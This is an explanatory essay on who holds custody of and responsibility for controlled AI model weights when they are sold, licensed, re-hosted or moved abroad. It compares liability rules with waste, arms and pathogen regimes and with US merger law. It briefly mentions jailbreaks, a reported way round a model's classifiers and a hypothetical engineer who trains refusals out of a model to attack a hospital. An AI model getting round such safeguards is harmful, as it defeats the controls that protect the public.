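# Custody of controlled AI capabilities when they change owner, country or provider

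## What custody of an AI capability means

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots and coding agents is a file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these billions or trillions of weights until a computer using them produces useful text or code. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives 2.8 trillion weights as the size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. At the same precision, it would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

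Some AI capabilities are equally useful to defenders and attackers, the leading example being the ability to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Such a capability is controlled when law, a contract or the developer's own policy restricts who may use it or pass it on. Custody is the power to decide who can copy, run, alter or delete the model, together with the duties that come with that power. Anyone who has custody is a custodian, and a model can have several at once. A transfer is any change in who owns, holds, hosts or can use a controlled capability. The definition is broad because a transfer can happen without the model file moving, such as when the company that owns it is sold or a user abroad gains remote access.

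### Law, contract and policy

*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists options for legal control of weights: bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and limits on access through an API, the interface by which other software sends requests to a hosted model. In June 2026 the US government applied one of these, export controls, to two models from the developer Anthropic.

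A contract binds the people who sign it, but no one else. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, cites the alleged military use of Meta's models despite a licence that forbade it, and concludes that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public. That conclusion is fair for weights that anyone can download, but it applies only partly to a single named customer with a negotiated licence, because the developer can identify, audit and sue that customer.

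Developer policy is the newest of these sources and now governs many day-to-day decisions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest cyber tools. In practice the sources overlap. A policy becomes a contract when a user accepts its terms, and a government may help decide who gets access under the policy.

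The source of a restriction determines who can lift it. A developer can change its own policy at any time, but both parties must agree to change a contract, and only the state can release anyone from an export control. A buyer who takes over a developer can therefore relax only some of the restrictions on its model.

### One model sold as two

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The two products share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards, the measures that limit what users can get from a model.

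Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, or about biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's outputs to give it similar abilities. Anthropic said that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involve any such fallback. In the company's own tests of offensive cyber tasks, with the classifiers set to block outright, Fable 5 made no progress, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards. Mythos 5 runs with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that drops the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber ones. The same model would then serve at least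 three groups, each under different limits.

Some safeguards are built into the model's weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a layered defence in which training also teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Those refusals remain after the weights are transferred, unless someone trains them out. Classifiers run separately on the host's computers, so a transfer of the weights does not include them. If "the same underlying model" means a single set of weights, as it appears to, then a copy of Fable 5 without Anthropic's classifiers would have roughly the cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

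A control can attach to the weights, the safeguards or the list of users, and each can change without the others. After Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, without announcing a new model. Admitting another defender to Mythos 5 changes only the list of users. Anthropic has kept this arrangement since the first pair of products, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes both products as one model, with Mythos open to organisations that apply and qualify.

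### How vetted users get access

Developers vet people instead of simply blocking requests because a user's purpose is often unclear from the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which opened the company's programme in February, gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may intend to repair the code or attack it, and knowing who is asking helps the developer judge which is more likely.

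Anthropic's programme began in April 2026 as Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model through Anthropic's API or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none needed a copy of the weights. In October Anthropic began moving these organisations into the top tier of a broader scheme.

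The present terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Its tiers run from Defense Access, which individuals can also get, through Red Team Access for up to 75 users per organisation, to Specialized Access for up to 25. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants prove their identity or their business registration and describe their security work, and organisations also attest to controls such as multi-factor authentication. Several of the terms bear directly on transfers:

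- Approval does not carry over to an applicant's other organisations. Even a company's ordinary Claude account and its developer account count as separate organisations.
- Approval covers internal work only. Using the model to serve customers takes a further approval for each service or product.
- Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

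OpenAI's scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals on some of the company's general models. Red, which individuals cannot currently apply for, also gives access to specialised, separately named Cyber models. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. OpenAI therefore uses both designs, attaching the control to a general model's safeguards in some cases and to a separate model in others. A commercial agreement does not guarantee access, and OpenAI forbids approved users to resell, proxy or embed it.

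Under either company's terms, a vetted user holds something close to a personal permit. It names an organisation and covers stated purposes, and the holder cannot sell it.

### Five things that come apart

The title to an AI model, possession of it, control over access to it, the ability to run it and liability for the harm it causes are normally split among different parties. Someone who buys a machine tool usually gets all five at once. Leases and thefts separate them, but people recognise those as special cases.

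Ownership means the legal rights in the model, which a developer can keep while many other people hold the file under licence. Possession means physically holding a copy of the weights. It may give no power, because a developer can encrypt the weights, and an encrypted copy is useless without the decryption key. Control of the keys is therefore a separate matter. It covers both the decryption keys and the administrator credentials used to set who may start the model, change its safeguards or open accounts on it.

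People can use a model without owning or possessing it. The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what each kind of user controls. A customer who reaches a model by API controls the prompt, the context and any checks they place around the call, but not the weights, the updates or the provider's logs. Someone who downloads open weights controls everything from then on and can remove trained-in refusals, but must also handle patches and records of origin without the developer's help.

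When someone else holds a model's weights, control over that copy passes largely from the developer to the holder. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers of a developer that hosts its own model: it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model altogether. According to the paper, the developer loses all of these powers over any copy of the weights that somebody downloads. This claim is strongest for unrestricted release, which the paper argues against. A developer that delivers encrypted weights to one customer and keeps the keys may retain some of these powers, if the customer's hardware can be trusted to protect the weights while the model runs.

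Dependence on the host also means that users can lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses and governments in allied countries lost the use of both models, without warning or contractual remedy, when Anthropic suspended them in June 2026 because of the export order. The weights had not moved or changed owner. Woodward and Rogoyski count control over inference, the running of an already trained model, among the forms of sovereignty that states with little or no AI capability of their own can achieve, but they think these states cannot train frontier models at the pace of the leaders.

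Legal responsibility is the duty to answer to a regulator, a court or the other party to a contract for what the model does and where it goes. It can fall on someone who has no copy of the model, and on several parties at once. It does not automatically move when any of the other four changes hands, and much of the difficulty with transfers comes from people assuming that it does.

### Kinds of transfer

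When a company that owns a model is sold, the buyer acquires its shares and so gains control of the model's owner. The model file can stay on the same disks under the same keys, but the people holding those keys now take orders from the buyer.

A sale or licence of a model's weights gives the recipient a copy. An outright sale also transfers ownership. Under a licence, the developer remains the owner, while the recipient possesses the copy and can usually run the model. The contract limits what the recipient may do with it, but the file itself does not enforce those limits.

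Giving users in another country access to a hosted model transfers only the ability to use it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led partnership among allies, describes two ways of sharing a model across a border. Users abroad can send requests directly to the hosted model, or the weights can go to a licensed body in the second country, which then serves users there. Users might notice little difference, but the second route creates a new custodian with a copy under another government's jurisdiction.

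Re-hosting means running the same weights on another organisation's computers or service. The owner and users may stay the same, but the safeguards outside the model then depend on the new host's systems. For example, Anthropic's terms for its cyber programme require by default that people can review automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support such review, so the programme is open there only to organisations with a data retention exemption.

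A derivative is a new model made from an old one by further training, merging, compression or distillation. The original's owner may have no part in making it. Deciding whether the old duties apply to the new model is harder here than in any of the other cases, because the new model may share few or none of the original's weights.

### Why a file is unlike a thing

Transferring a model's weights means copying a file, so the sender, unlike the seller of a machine, still has the model unless it also deletes its copy, and deletion is hard to prove. The number of holders therefore tends to grow over time, and "returning" a model means little more than promising to have kept no copy.

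The second difference is that a capability can move without the file, through API access, distillation or the failure of a safeguard. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a universal jailbreak (a prompt that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour) could give an ordinary Fable 5 user much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted defenders. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that outside testers found no such prompt in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. The company also thought it was likely impossible to rule out such prompts completely. Even an accurate inventory of the model's copies would not show that someone had found one.

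A file can also move without the capability, when the recipient has no key or no computers big enough to run it. A custodian therefore has to keep separate counts of the files and of the users who can run them.

### The shared example

An invented case illustrates these distinctions. Developer A, in California, has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations. Some laws use this measure of computing effort to decide which models carry extra duties. The weights fill about 1 terabyte. Like Anthropic's pair, A's model comes in a general version with strong safeguards and a restricted version for vetted cyber defenders, both from the same weights. Cloud B hosts it in Virginia and Ireland. Customer D, one of the vetted defenders, runs a copy of the weights on its own premises under a licence for internal work. A chose a vetted customer for this because anyone who can run the weights on their own machines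 can also run them without the classifiers. Company C, whose parent is in another country, wants to buy A.

| | Who has it at the start |
|---|---|
| Ownership | A |
| Possession of a copy | A; B, in Virginia and in Ireland; D, on its premises |
| Control of the keys | A, for its own copies and those at B; D, for the copy on its premises |
| Ability to use | A's staff; the public, through B, for the general version; vetted defenders, through B, for the restricted version; D's approved staff |
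| Legal responsibility | A, as developer; B and D, for the duties that their contracts and the law place on them |

C has none of the five. B stores the weights on its disks in two countries but has no decryption key of its own. The weights must still be decrypted in some form whenever B's machines run the model. D owns only its licence, but only A and D could remove the safeguards immediately without asking anyone.

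## Deciding who stays responsible after a handover

Responsibility for an AI model consists of duties to prevent harm, such as vetting users and repairing safeguards, and liability to pay for harm that occurs. A handover can split these between different parties. For example, a developer that has licensed out a copy may still owe damages for misuse that only the recipient could have prevented. If nobody settles in advance who is responsible for what, each side can assume the other is responsible. Some evidence suggests that AI developers do assume this.

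### How developers pass responsibility along

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open source and academia. The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines lay outside their power or their job, and some work fell to "the next or previous person in the chain". Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, attributes this to modularity, which means building systems from standard parts so that nobody has to understand all of them. People find it hard to feel responsible for flaws in a model they did not train, or for misuse by users they will never meet, because they cannot easily judge either.

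Those interviews predate ChatGPT, but later work finds the same habit. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. One wanted a licence under which the owner takes no responsibility for anything users do. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model's documentation, reasoning that "we just provide the files". A third said they evaluated models much more when building them for particular customers, because those customers wanted proof of performance. That is mildly encouraging for a case like D's, where the developer knows the recipient by name, though proving that a model performs well is not the same as preventing its misuse.

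Standard contracts shift responsibility in the same direction. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six disclaimed any assurance of quality and made users solely responsible for the outputs. The study did not cover business contracts, where a customer like D has more room to bargain. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations as one condition under which accountability for AI breaks down altogether. The four rules below are different ways of closing such a gap.

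### Keeping it with the original developer

This rule assumes that the hazard comes from training, and that whoever did the training understands it best. There is a good practical argument for it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that some risks are easier to deal with in the model itself than in every product built on it, since one change to the model replaces many overlapping safeguards in those products. The rule also stops a developer from shedding its liability by selling to a company with no money.

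But the developer may no longer be able to prevent the harm. A cannot see what D does with its copy or switch it off. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, think it unlikely that an original developer could predict or address the risks of every later modification. The recipient, in turn, has little reason to spend money on security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, in which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, exempting one leads that party to invest too little in prevention.

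Defenders of the rule can reply that the developer chose to give up control. A could have kept the decryption keys or refused D a copy. This is a fair reason to hold A responsible for its choice of customer and for the model's condition at handover. That reason weakens as D makes its own decisions about staff, security and changes to the model.

### Passing it wholly to the recipient

A rule that transfers all responsibility to the buyer assumes that control and knowledge move with the model and that the price reflects the risk. Because the buyer will bear the whole loss, it has a strong reason to investigate before it signs. Regulators have one party to deal with, and developers can leave the business. A clause that New York later dropped from its frontier-AI law would have applied roughly this rule to outright sales.

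A contract can transfer ownership of a model without transferring the ability to make it safe. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and argues that recording someone as its owner does not make them responsible for layers they cannot control. Knowledge of the model's risks may not transfer either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user of a system may be unaware of its risks: suppliers keep what they know confidential, suppliers do not know that they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when several suppliers' parts interact.

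Making the sender disclose its test results and known weaknesses deals with the first of those three reasons but does little about the other two. The rule also frees the sender from every duty, even if the sender keeps a copy.

### Sharing it

Several parties could usually have prevented the harm, and this rule holds each responsible to the extent that it could have. Dries Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026) compares AI with drink-driving. The driver is responsible, but in many US states so is a bar that served the driver when they were visibly drunk. On that view, A would be responsible for continuing to support D after warning signs, and D for what its engineers did. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge of it, control over it and capacity to prevent it. Under the scheme in *Where Intention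 Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a customer that removes the safeguards from a model it accesses by API increases its own share of responsibility and reduces the developer's.

EU law already divides some liability between companies. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product, and a firm that substantially modifies a product can take on the maker's liability. Member states must implement the directive by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Where product-safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, the definition published by EUR-Lex covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. If a developer predicted in that assessment that customers would remove a model's refusals, a customer who removed them might therefore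 not take on the developer's liability. It is unclear whether the EU will go further. The EU has dropped the proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

Sharing responsibility has two weaknesses. A victim may be unable to prove who contributed what, and parties who share a duty may each leave it to the other. The first weakness has known remedies. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would put the burden of proof on the companies and pool some of the costs. It cites the US vaccine injury fund, which pays about 60 per cent of its awards through settlements that make no finding on whether the vaccine caused the injury. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, argues for joint and several liability among negligent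 deployers and users. A victim could then collect the full sum from any one of them, even if another were bankrupt. The study's results suggest that jurors would not find an innocent company at fault just because it could pay.

None of this establishes who should revoke an account outside working hours. Sharing responsibility works only if someone also writes down which party does each task.

### Attaching it to the model

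This rule resembles the property covenants that bind each new owner of a piece of land. It treats the hazard as part of the item, so conditions such as "internal use only" apply to whoever holds the model, including people who never dealt with A. This is a major advantage over a contract, because the fifth buyer in a chain of sales would be under the same conditions as the first.

A buyer of land can find a covenant in the register, but a model file can lose its name, documentation and licence in a single copy, and an altered version may not be recognisable as the same model. The rule could then burden people who did not know that any conditions existed. Its supporters can respond by limiting it to those who knew, or should have known, where the model came from. That is fairer, but it makes the rule depend on tracing the model's origin. The rule also needs legislation, because A cannot impose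 duties on strangers by private agreement.

### A sale followed by a misuse

Suppose C buys all the shares in A, then moves the weights, the safety staff and the customer contracts into one of its own companies. A still exists but has very little money. Three months later, an engineer at D trains the refusals out of D's copy of the model and uses it to break into a hospital's network.

Some facts are the same under every rule. Only D can switch off its copy at once. C can end D's licence and warn other customers, but it has no access to D's machines. C has the most money and now employs the people who understand the model's abilities, and D knows its own engineers. A's former shareholders have the proceeds of the sale and owe nothing under any of the rules.

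| Rule | Who answers | Can they prevent it? | Do they know the hazard? | Can they pay? | Who has no duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with the developer | A | No | No, the staff have left | No | C and D |
| Passes to the recipient | D, for its copy | Yes | Its engineers, yes; the model, only in part | Up to D's own means | A and C |
| Shared | A, C and D | D can stop it; C can warn others | Yes, between them | Yes, mainly C | Nobody, though each may wait for the others |
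| Attached to the model | D; C for its own copies | D can | As far as the conditions reveal it | D; C only if it also broke a condition | A, once it holds no copy |

Leaving responsibility with the developer gives the worst result here, and a reorganisation was enough to cause it. A version of the rule that transferred responsibility to C along with the business would do much better, but C would then be answering for a model it did not train, so this would no longer be the original rule.

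Passing all responsibility to the recipient deals well with the engineer but protects the next victim poorly, because C's staff would have no obligation to investigate. They are the people most likely to work out how the refusals were removed and whether other licensees' copies have the same weakness. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. D is best placed to halt the attack and C to prevent a repeat, and full compensation may require C's money. Shared responsibility with named tasks therefore suits this case best. Conditions attached to the model are a useful addition for later holders.

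### Hazardous waste: liability that outlasts the handover

US law has dealt with a similar problem since 1980. Section 107 of the Superfund law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, can make any of these parties pay to clean up a contaminated site: its present owner, whoever owned or ran it when the waste arrived, transporters who chose the site, and anyone who arranged for the disposal of waste they owned or possessed. A factory that paid a contractor to take its waste away can still owe money if the contractor's site leaks. Courts generally let the government recover the full cost from any one of these parties, unless that party shows that its part of the harm is separable.

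Companies may agree on who will reimburse whom, but this does not remove their liability under the statute. The statute also provides a narrow defence for harm caused solely by a third party, if the defendant took due care and guarded against foreseeable acts. The defence generally does not cover third parties who have a contract with the defendant. Applied to AI by analogy, A could not use this defence if its licensee D misused the capability, but might be able to use it if a burglar at D's premises caused the harm.

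The statute also let the owner of a permitted disposal site transfer liability for it to a federal fund, after closing the site properly and monitoring it for up to five years without trouble. Congress later abolished the fund, so the arrangement is useful only as a design.

A form called a manifest travels with each load of waste. According to *General requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the producer names a permitted facility on the manifest and may name one alternate. If the transporter can deliver to neither, the producer must choose another facility or have the waste returned. The facility signs the manifest when the waste arrives. According to J. J. Keller's *Exception reporting* (2026), a large producer that has no signed copy after 45 days must make enquiries, and after 60 days it must file a report with the Environmental Protection Agency.

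The comparison with waste disposal fails in three ways. A signed manifest accounts for a lorry-load of waste because the load leaves the factory when it goes to the landfill, but a signed receipt for A's weights accounts for only one copy, and there may be others. The deadlines are also far too long, because copying A's terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. And companies arrange for disposal of things they no longer want, while A licenses its model because it is useful, so liability as severe as Superfund's would discourage some transfers that benefit defenders.

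### Arms: permission for the next transfer

Under US arms rules, set out in the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles*, anyone who wants to resell or transfer an exported weapon to a new user, use or destination generally needs prior written approval from the State Department, even after the weapon has been built into another product. A request for approval identifies the original licence, the goods, and the new user, use and destination. The commercial invoice must carry a notice of the transfer limits, so the recipient cannot easily claim ignorance of them.

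Transferring control of an aircraft, ship or satellite on the US munitions list to a foreign person counts as an export, even if it stays in the United States. A similar rule for AI models would apply to C's purchase when C gains power over A's keyholders, even if no file crosses a border.

Consent rules depend on someone noticing a transfer made without consent. If a missile goes to the wrong buyer, an inspector can discover the loss by counting what remains in the armoury, but D's copy would look the same after an employee had duplicated it. The request form has a field for quantity, which means little when the recipient can make more copies. The provision on built-in parts works reasonably well for a product that contains A's weights, but less well for a distilled model, which contains none of them.

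### Pathogens: approval before, confirmation after

A laboratory that sends out a vial of dangerous bacteria can keep a culture of the same strain, and the recipient can grow more. In that respect, pathogens are the closest of these comparisons to AI models. The US transfer rule, 42 CFR 73.16, as reproduced by FindLaw, applies to both sender and recipient. With narrow exceptions, before the transfer the recipient must have a registration covering that particular agent and a federal agency must authorise the transfer. The authorisation lasts 30 days and becomes void immediately if the facts supporting it change.

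The recipient must submit a completed form within two business days of receipt, and must report a package that is more than 48 hours late. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) adds that a package is "received" only when the intended person takes possession of it, not when it reaches the loading dock, and that this person must check the contents.

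Much of this would suit A and D. An approval that lapses when the facts change would stop a transfer to D if someone else had bought D the week before. The late-package alarm would not reveal the theft of a file, however, because an intercepted file still arrives on time. Copying weights also takes only storage, whereas growing bacteria takes a laboratory and some skill. The rule exempts transfers within one organisation under a single registration, which would be too generous for AI because C could spread copies across its offices without approval.

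### A proposed division of duties

The following division is a proposal, not a description of existing law. It assigns the tasks using the four criteria from *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* and borrows from each of the three regimes. It is meant only for controlled capabilities, since the burden would be hard to justify for ordinary models.

A handover takes effect when the recipient has checked that it holds the right file and signed for it. Until then, the sender remains fully responsible. If a company is sold and no file moves, the handover takes effect when the buyer gains control over the people who hold the keys.

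These duties pass to the recipient at that moment:

- vetting users and deciding who may run the model
- protecting the weights and any keys it holds
- running the safeguards around the model and keeping logs
- stopping misuse of its copy
- obtaining the sender's consent before passing the model on
- assessing any change it makes to the model

A duty passes to the recipient only if the means to perform it pass too. If A kept the decryption keys for D's copy, the duty to control when that copy starts would stay with A. For changes to the model, Williams and colleagues suggest a workable test based on the developer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A recipient that stays within the developer's safety case could rely on it, but one that removes the model's refusals would have to make its own.

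The sender keeps a shorter list, for two years or for as long as it holds a copy of the model, whichever is longer:

- warning recipients about newly discovered weaknesses
- supplying the fixes it makes for its own copies
- answering technical questions and preserving its test results
- maintaining insurance or other funds to meet claims

The two-year period is a judgement, because there is no evidence yet about how long recipients need such help. Tying the help to whether the sender keeps a copy has a firmer basis, because a sender mostly cannot investigate a new weakness once it has deleted the model. The sender should remain liable after the two years for its own mistakes before the handover, such as hiding a known flaw or ignoring warning signs about the recipient.

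Both sides owe the remaining duties for as long as either holds the model:

- reporting loss or serious misuse to each other within 24 hours
- keeping matching records of the transfer
- telling each other before a sale or reorganisation, and binding any successor to the same terms
- compensating victims in full where both were negligent, then dividing the cost between themselves

A and D could put most of this into a contract today. But it would take legislation to let the victim recover the full sum from either company, or to impose any duty on later holders who signed nothing. As under Superfund, the companies could still agree on who reimburses whom, but that agreement would not affect the victim's claim.

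Developers will object that continuing duties make every licence a long-term burden. Williams and colleagues see a similar danger in regulating original developers, who might respond by restricting modifications too much. A might well stop licensing copies to smaller defenders, who may need them most. The time limit and the fixed list of tasks reduce this risk but do not remove it. Those defenders could still use hosted access, and some reluctance to hand out copies of a model that can break into networks is reasonable.

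In the invented case, C would take over A's outstanding duties along with its staff and contracts, so the reorganisation would not leave those duties with an empty company. D would be responsible for its engineer's attack on the hospital and would have a day to report it. C would then have to investigate how the model's refusals were removed and warn the other licensees. C would owe the hospital money only if it or A had been negligent, for example by ignoring earlier signs of trouble at D. If a thief had copied the weights from D, the duties to report and investigate would be the same, but the thief would have signed no agreement, and the hospital could recover money from C or D only by showing that one of them had been negligent.

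## Selling a company or its models

Until a contract or statute divides the duties this way, the legal form of a sale largely determines which of A's duties C takes on. There are three usual ways to buy a business, and a buyer can also license the model without buying the business.

In a share purchase, C buys A's shares, and A remains the same legal person with the same contracts and debts. In a merger, two companies become one, and the survivor automatically takes on the rights and debts of both. Many US buyers prefer a variant called a reverse triangular merger. C sets up an empty subsidiary and merges it into A, which survives as C's subsidiary. In an asset purchase, C picks what it wants, such as the weights, the training code and some customer contracts, and A keeps the rest.

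These are the usual defaults in the US, most of which the parties can change by agreement:

| | Contracts | Permits | Liabilities | Published safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Stay with A, though some let the other side leave on a change of control | Usually stay with A; some require notice or new approval | Stay with A, which C now owns | Still A's, but C can have A rewrite them |
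| Merger of A into C | Pass to C, unless their terms prevent it | Often need approval or reissue | Pass to C | Pass to C only where they bind A in law |
| Asset purchase | Pass only if A assigns them, often with the other side's consent | Generally stay with A | Stay with A, with exceptions | Stay with A |
| Licence of weights | A's stay with A; C has only the licence | C needs its own | Each answers for its own conduct | Reach C only through the terms of the licence |

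Contracts cause more trouble than the table shows. Suppose that D's licence forbids assignment (transfer to another company) without A's consent, and that one of A's rivals buys D through a reverse triangular merger. D still exists after the merger, and courts have disagreed about whether this counts as an assignment. In 2013 a Delaware court held that it does not, in a dispute between Meso Scale Diagnostics and Roche. A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in 1991 for a software licence from Oracle. Since A is in California, it should not rely on an ordinary assignment clause. A can avoid this uncertainty with a clause that lets it end the licence on any change of control over D.

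An asset sale can transfer a model without its licences. If A sells the weights to C but leaves D's licence off the list of transferred assets, A still owes D support for a model it no longer owns, and D is running C's model without a contract with C.

A safety promise on a company's website is usually weaker than a contract, because nobody in particular can enforce it. State law has made some of these promises legally binding. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. C could therefore buy A's shares and legally weaken A's framework the next day, because SB 53 prescribes which topics a framework must cover but not how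 strict it must be. C could not leave the old framework online and have A ignore it, since that would breach both the duty to follow the framework and the ban on misleading statements about it. In an asset purchase, A's framework does not bind C, and C must write its own only if it counts as a developer.

### When a buyer inherits the seller's liabilities

US courts start from the rule that someone who buys a company's assets does not take on its liabilities. The traditional exceptions to this rule, known together as successor liability, make the buyer liable in four situations:

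- The buyer agreed, expressly or by implication, to take the liability on.
- The deal is a merger in all but name, for example because C pays in its own shares and A then dissolves.
- The buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, with the same owners and managers under a new name.
- The parties arranged the transfer to defeat the seller's creditors.

The last of these is important in the hospital case, where C moved A's business into another of its companies. If that company had paid a fair price, A would still have the cash, unless C had taken it out. So someone with a claim against A for earlier negligence would have a good argument for collecting from the company that received the business, though they would have to litigate to find out whether they could.

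California has a further exception for product lines. In Ray v. Alad (1977), its Supreme Court held a company liable for an injury from a ladder that an earlier company had made. The defendant had bought the earlier company's plant, inventory and trade name, and kept making the same ladders. The court reasoned that the purchase had all but destroyed the victim's claim against the original maker, and that the buyer could spread the cost and was profiting from the original maker's reputation. All three reasons would apply if C kept selling A's model under A's name while A dissolved. But the exception is part of product liability law, and courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, or whether a model that a criminal misuses is defective.

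The test for holding a buyer liable for a seller's export violations may be even looser. In 1997, Sigma-Aldrich, a US chemicals company, acquired the business of a smaller supplier, Research Biochemicals. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers most US export controls, Research Biochemicals had shipped biological toxins abroad without licences, and the shipments continued for more than a year after the purchase. BIS charged Sigma-Aldrich companies with violations from both before and after the purchase. The companies argued that a buyer of assets is not liable for the seller's earlier violations.

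In August 2002 an administrative law judge rejected that defence and asked whether the business had substantially continued. The relevant factors were whether the buyer kept the same staff, premises, assets and operations, made the same products, used the same name, and presented itself to the public as the same business. Sigma-Aldrich settled that November for $1.76 million.

The ruling is weak precedent because the case settled and no court reviewed it. Federal appeals courts have since rejected the substantial-continuity test in several Superfund cases. A buyer of an AI company should still take the ruling seriously, because it will nearly always want the same engineers working on the same model under the same name. C would meet most of the judge's factors on the day the sale closed. A's past violations might also be much harder to find than crates of toxin, since sharing a folder with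 the wrong person can be a violation.

### Why an export licence stays behind

The buyer of a business can become liable for its past exports, but does not automatically receive its export licences. Under the US export regulations (15 CFR 750.10), a licence holder needs prior written approval from BIS to transfer its licence to anyone. The new holder must be subject to US jurisdiction, be a principal party to the export, and take on all the powers and responsibilities under the licence. BIS will approve only one transfer of the same licence. The current holder applies by letter, explaining why it wants the transfer, identifying the licences and the legal document behind the change, and stating whether anyone is paying for the licences.

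The rule exists because BIS grants a licence based on facts about a particular exporter, recipient and use. If buyers could acquire licences freely, a company that BIS would have refused could buy one already granted to another company.

Suppose A holds a licence to send its restricted version to B's data centre in Ireland. If C buys A's assets, exports under that licence must stop at closing unless BIS has approved the licence's transfer. C would probably need a US subsidiary to receive the licence. If C buys A's shares instead, A keeps the licence, but it still covers only the exports it describes. Sending the weights to engineers at C's parent would be a different export, even though the parent now owns the company that made them.

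### Whether a buyer counts as a developer

California and New York base their frontier-AI duties on who trained a model rather than who owns it, while EU law bases its duties on who places the model on the market. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and a frontier model as a broadly capable one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A's model was trained with 3×10^26 operations, three times the threshold.

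The definitions are easy to apply to a share purchase, because A is still the company that trained the model. In a merger, C would find it hard to deny that it took on A's position along with its debts. The definitions are harder to apply to an asset purchase, because C acquires finished weights and trains nothing.

On a narrow reading, neither law then covers C, because C did not train the model or start training it, and neither definition mentions owners, buyers or successors. C also fails a second test in the definition, which requires the developer to be a person who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold to train the model.

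A broader reading relies on the rule for counting computing power. The total for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If C fine-tunes A's weights with 10^24 operations, the new model's total is 3.01×10^26, well over the threshold, and C has trained it in the ordinary sense of the word. The rule looks designed to stop companies that build on an existing model from counting only their own addition. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* both describe the measure as cumulative, but neither discusses what happens when different companies did the computing.

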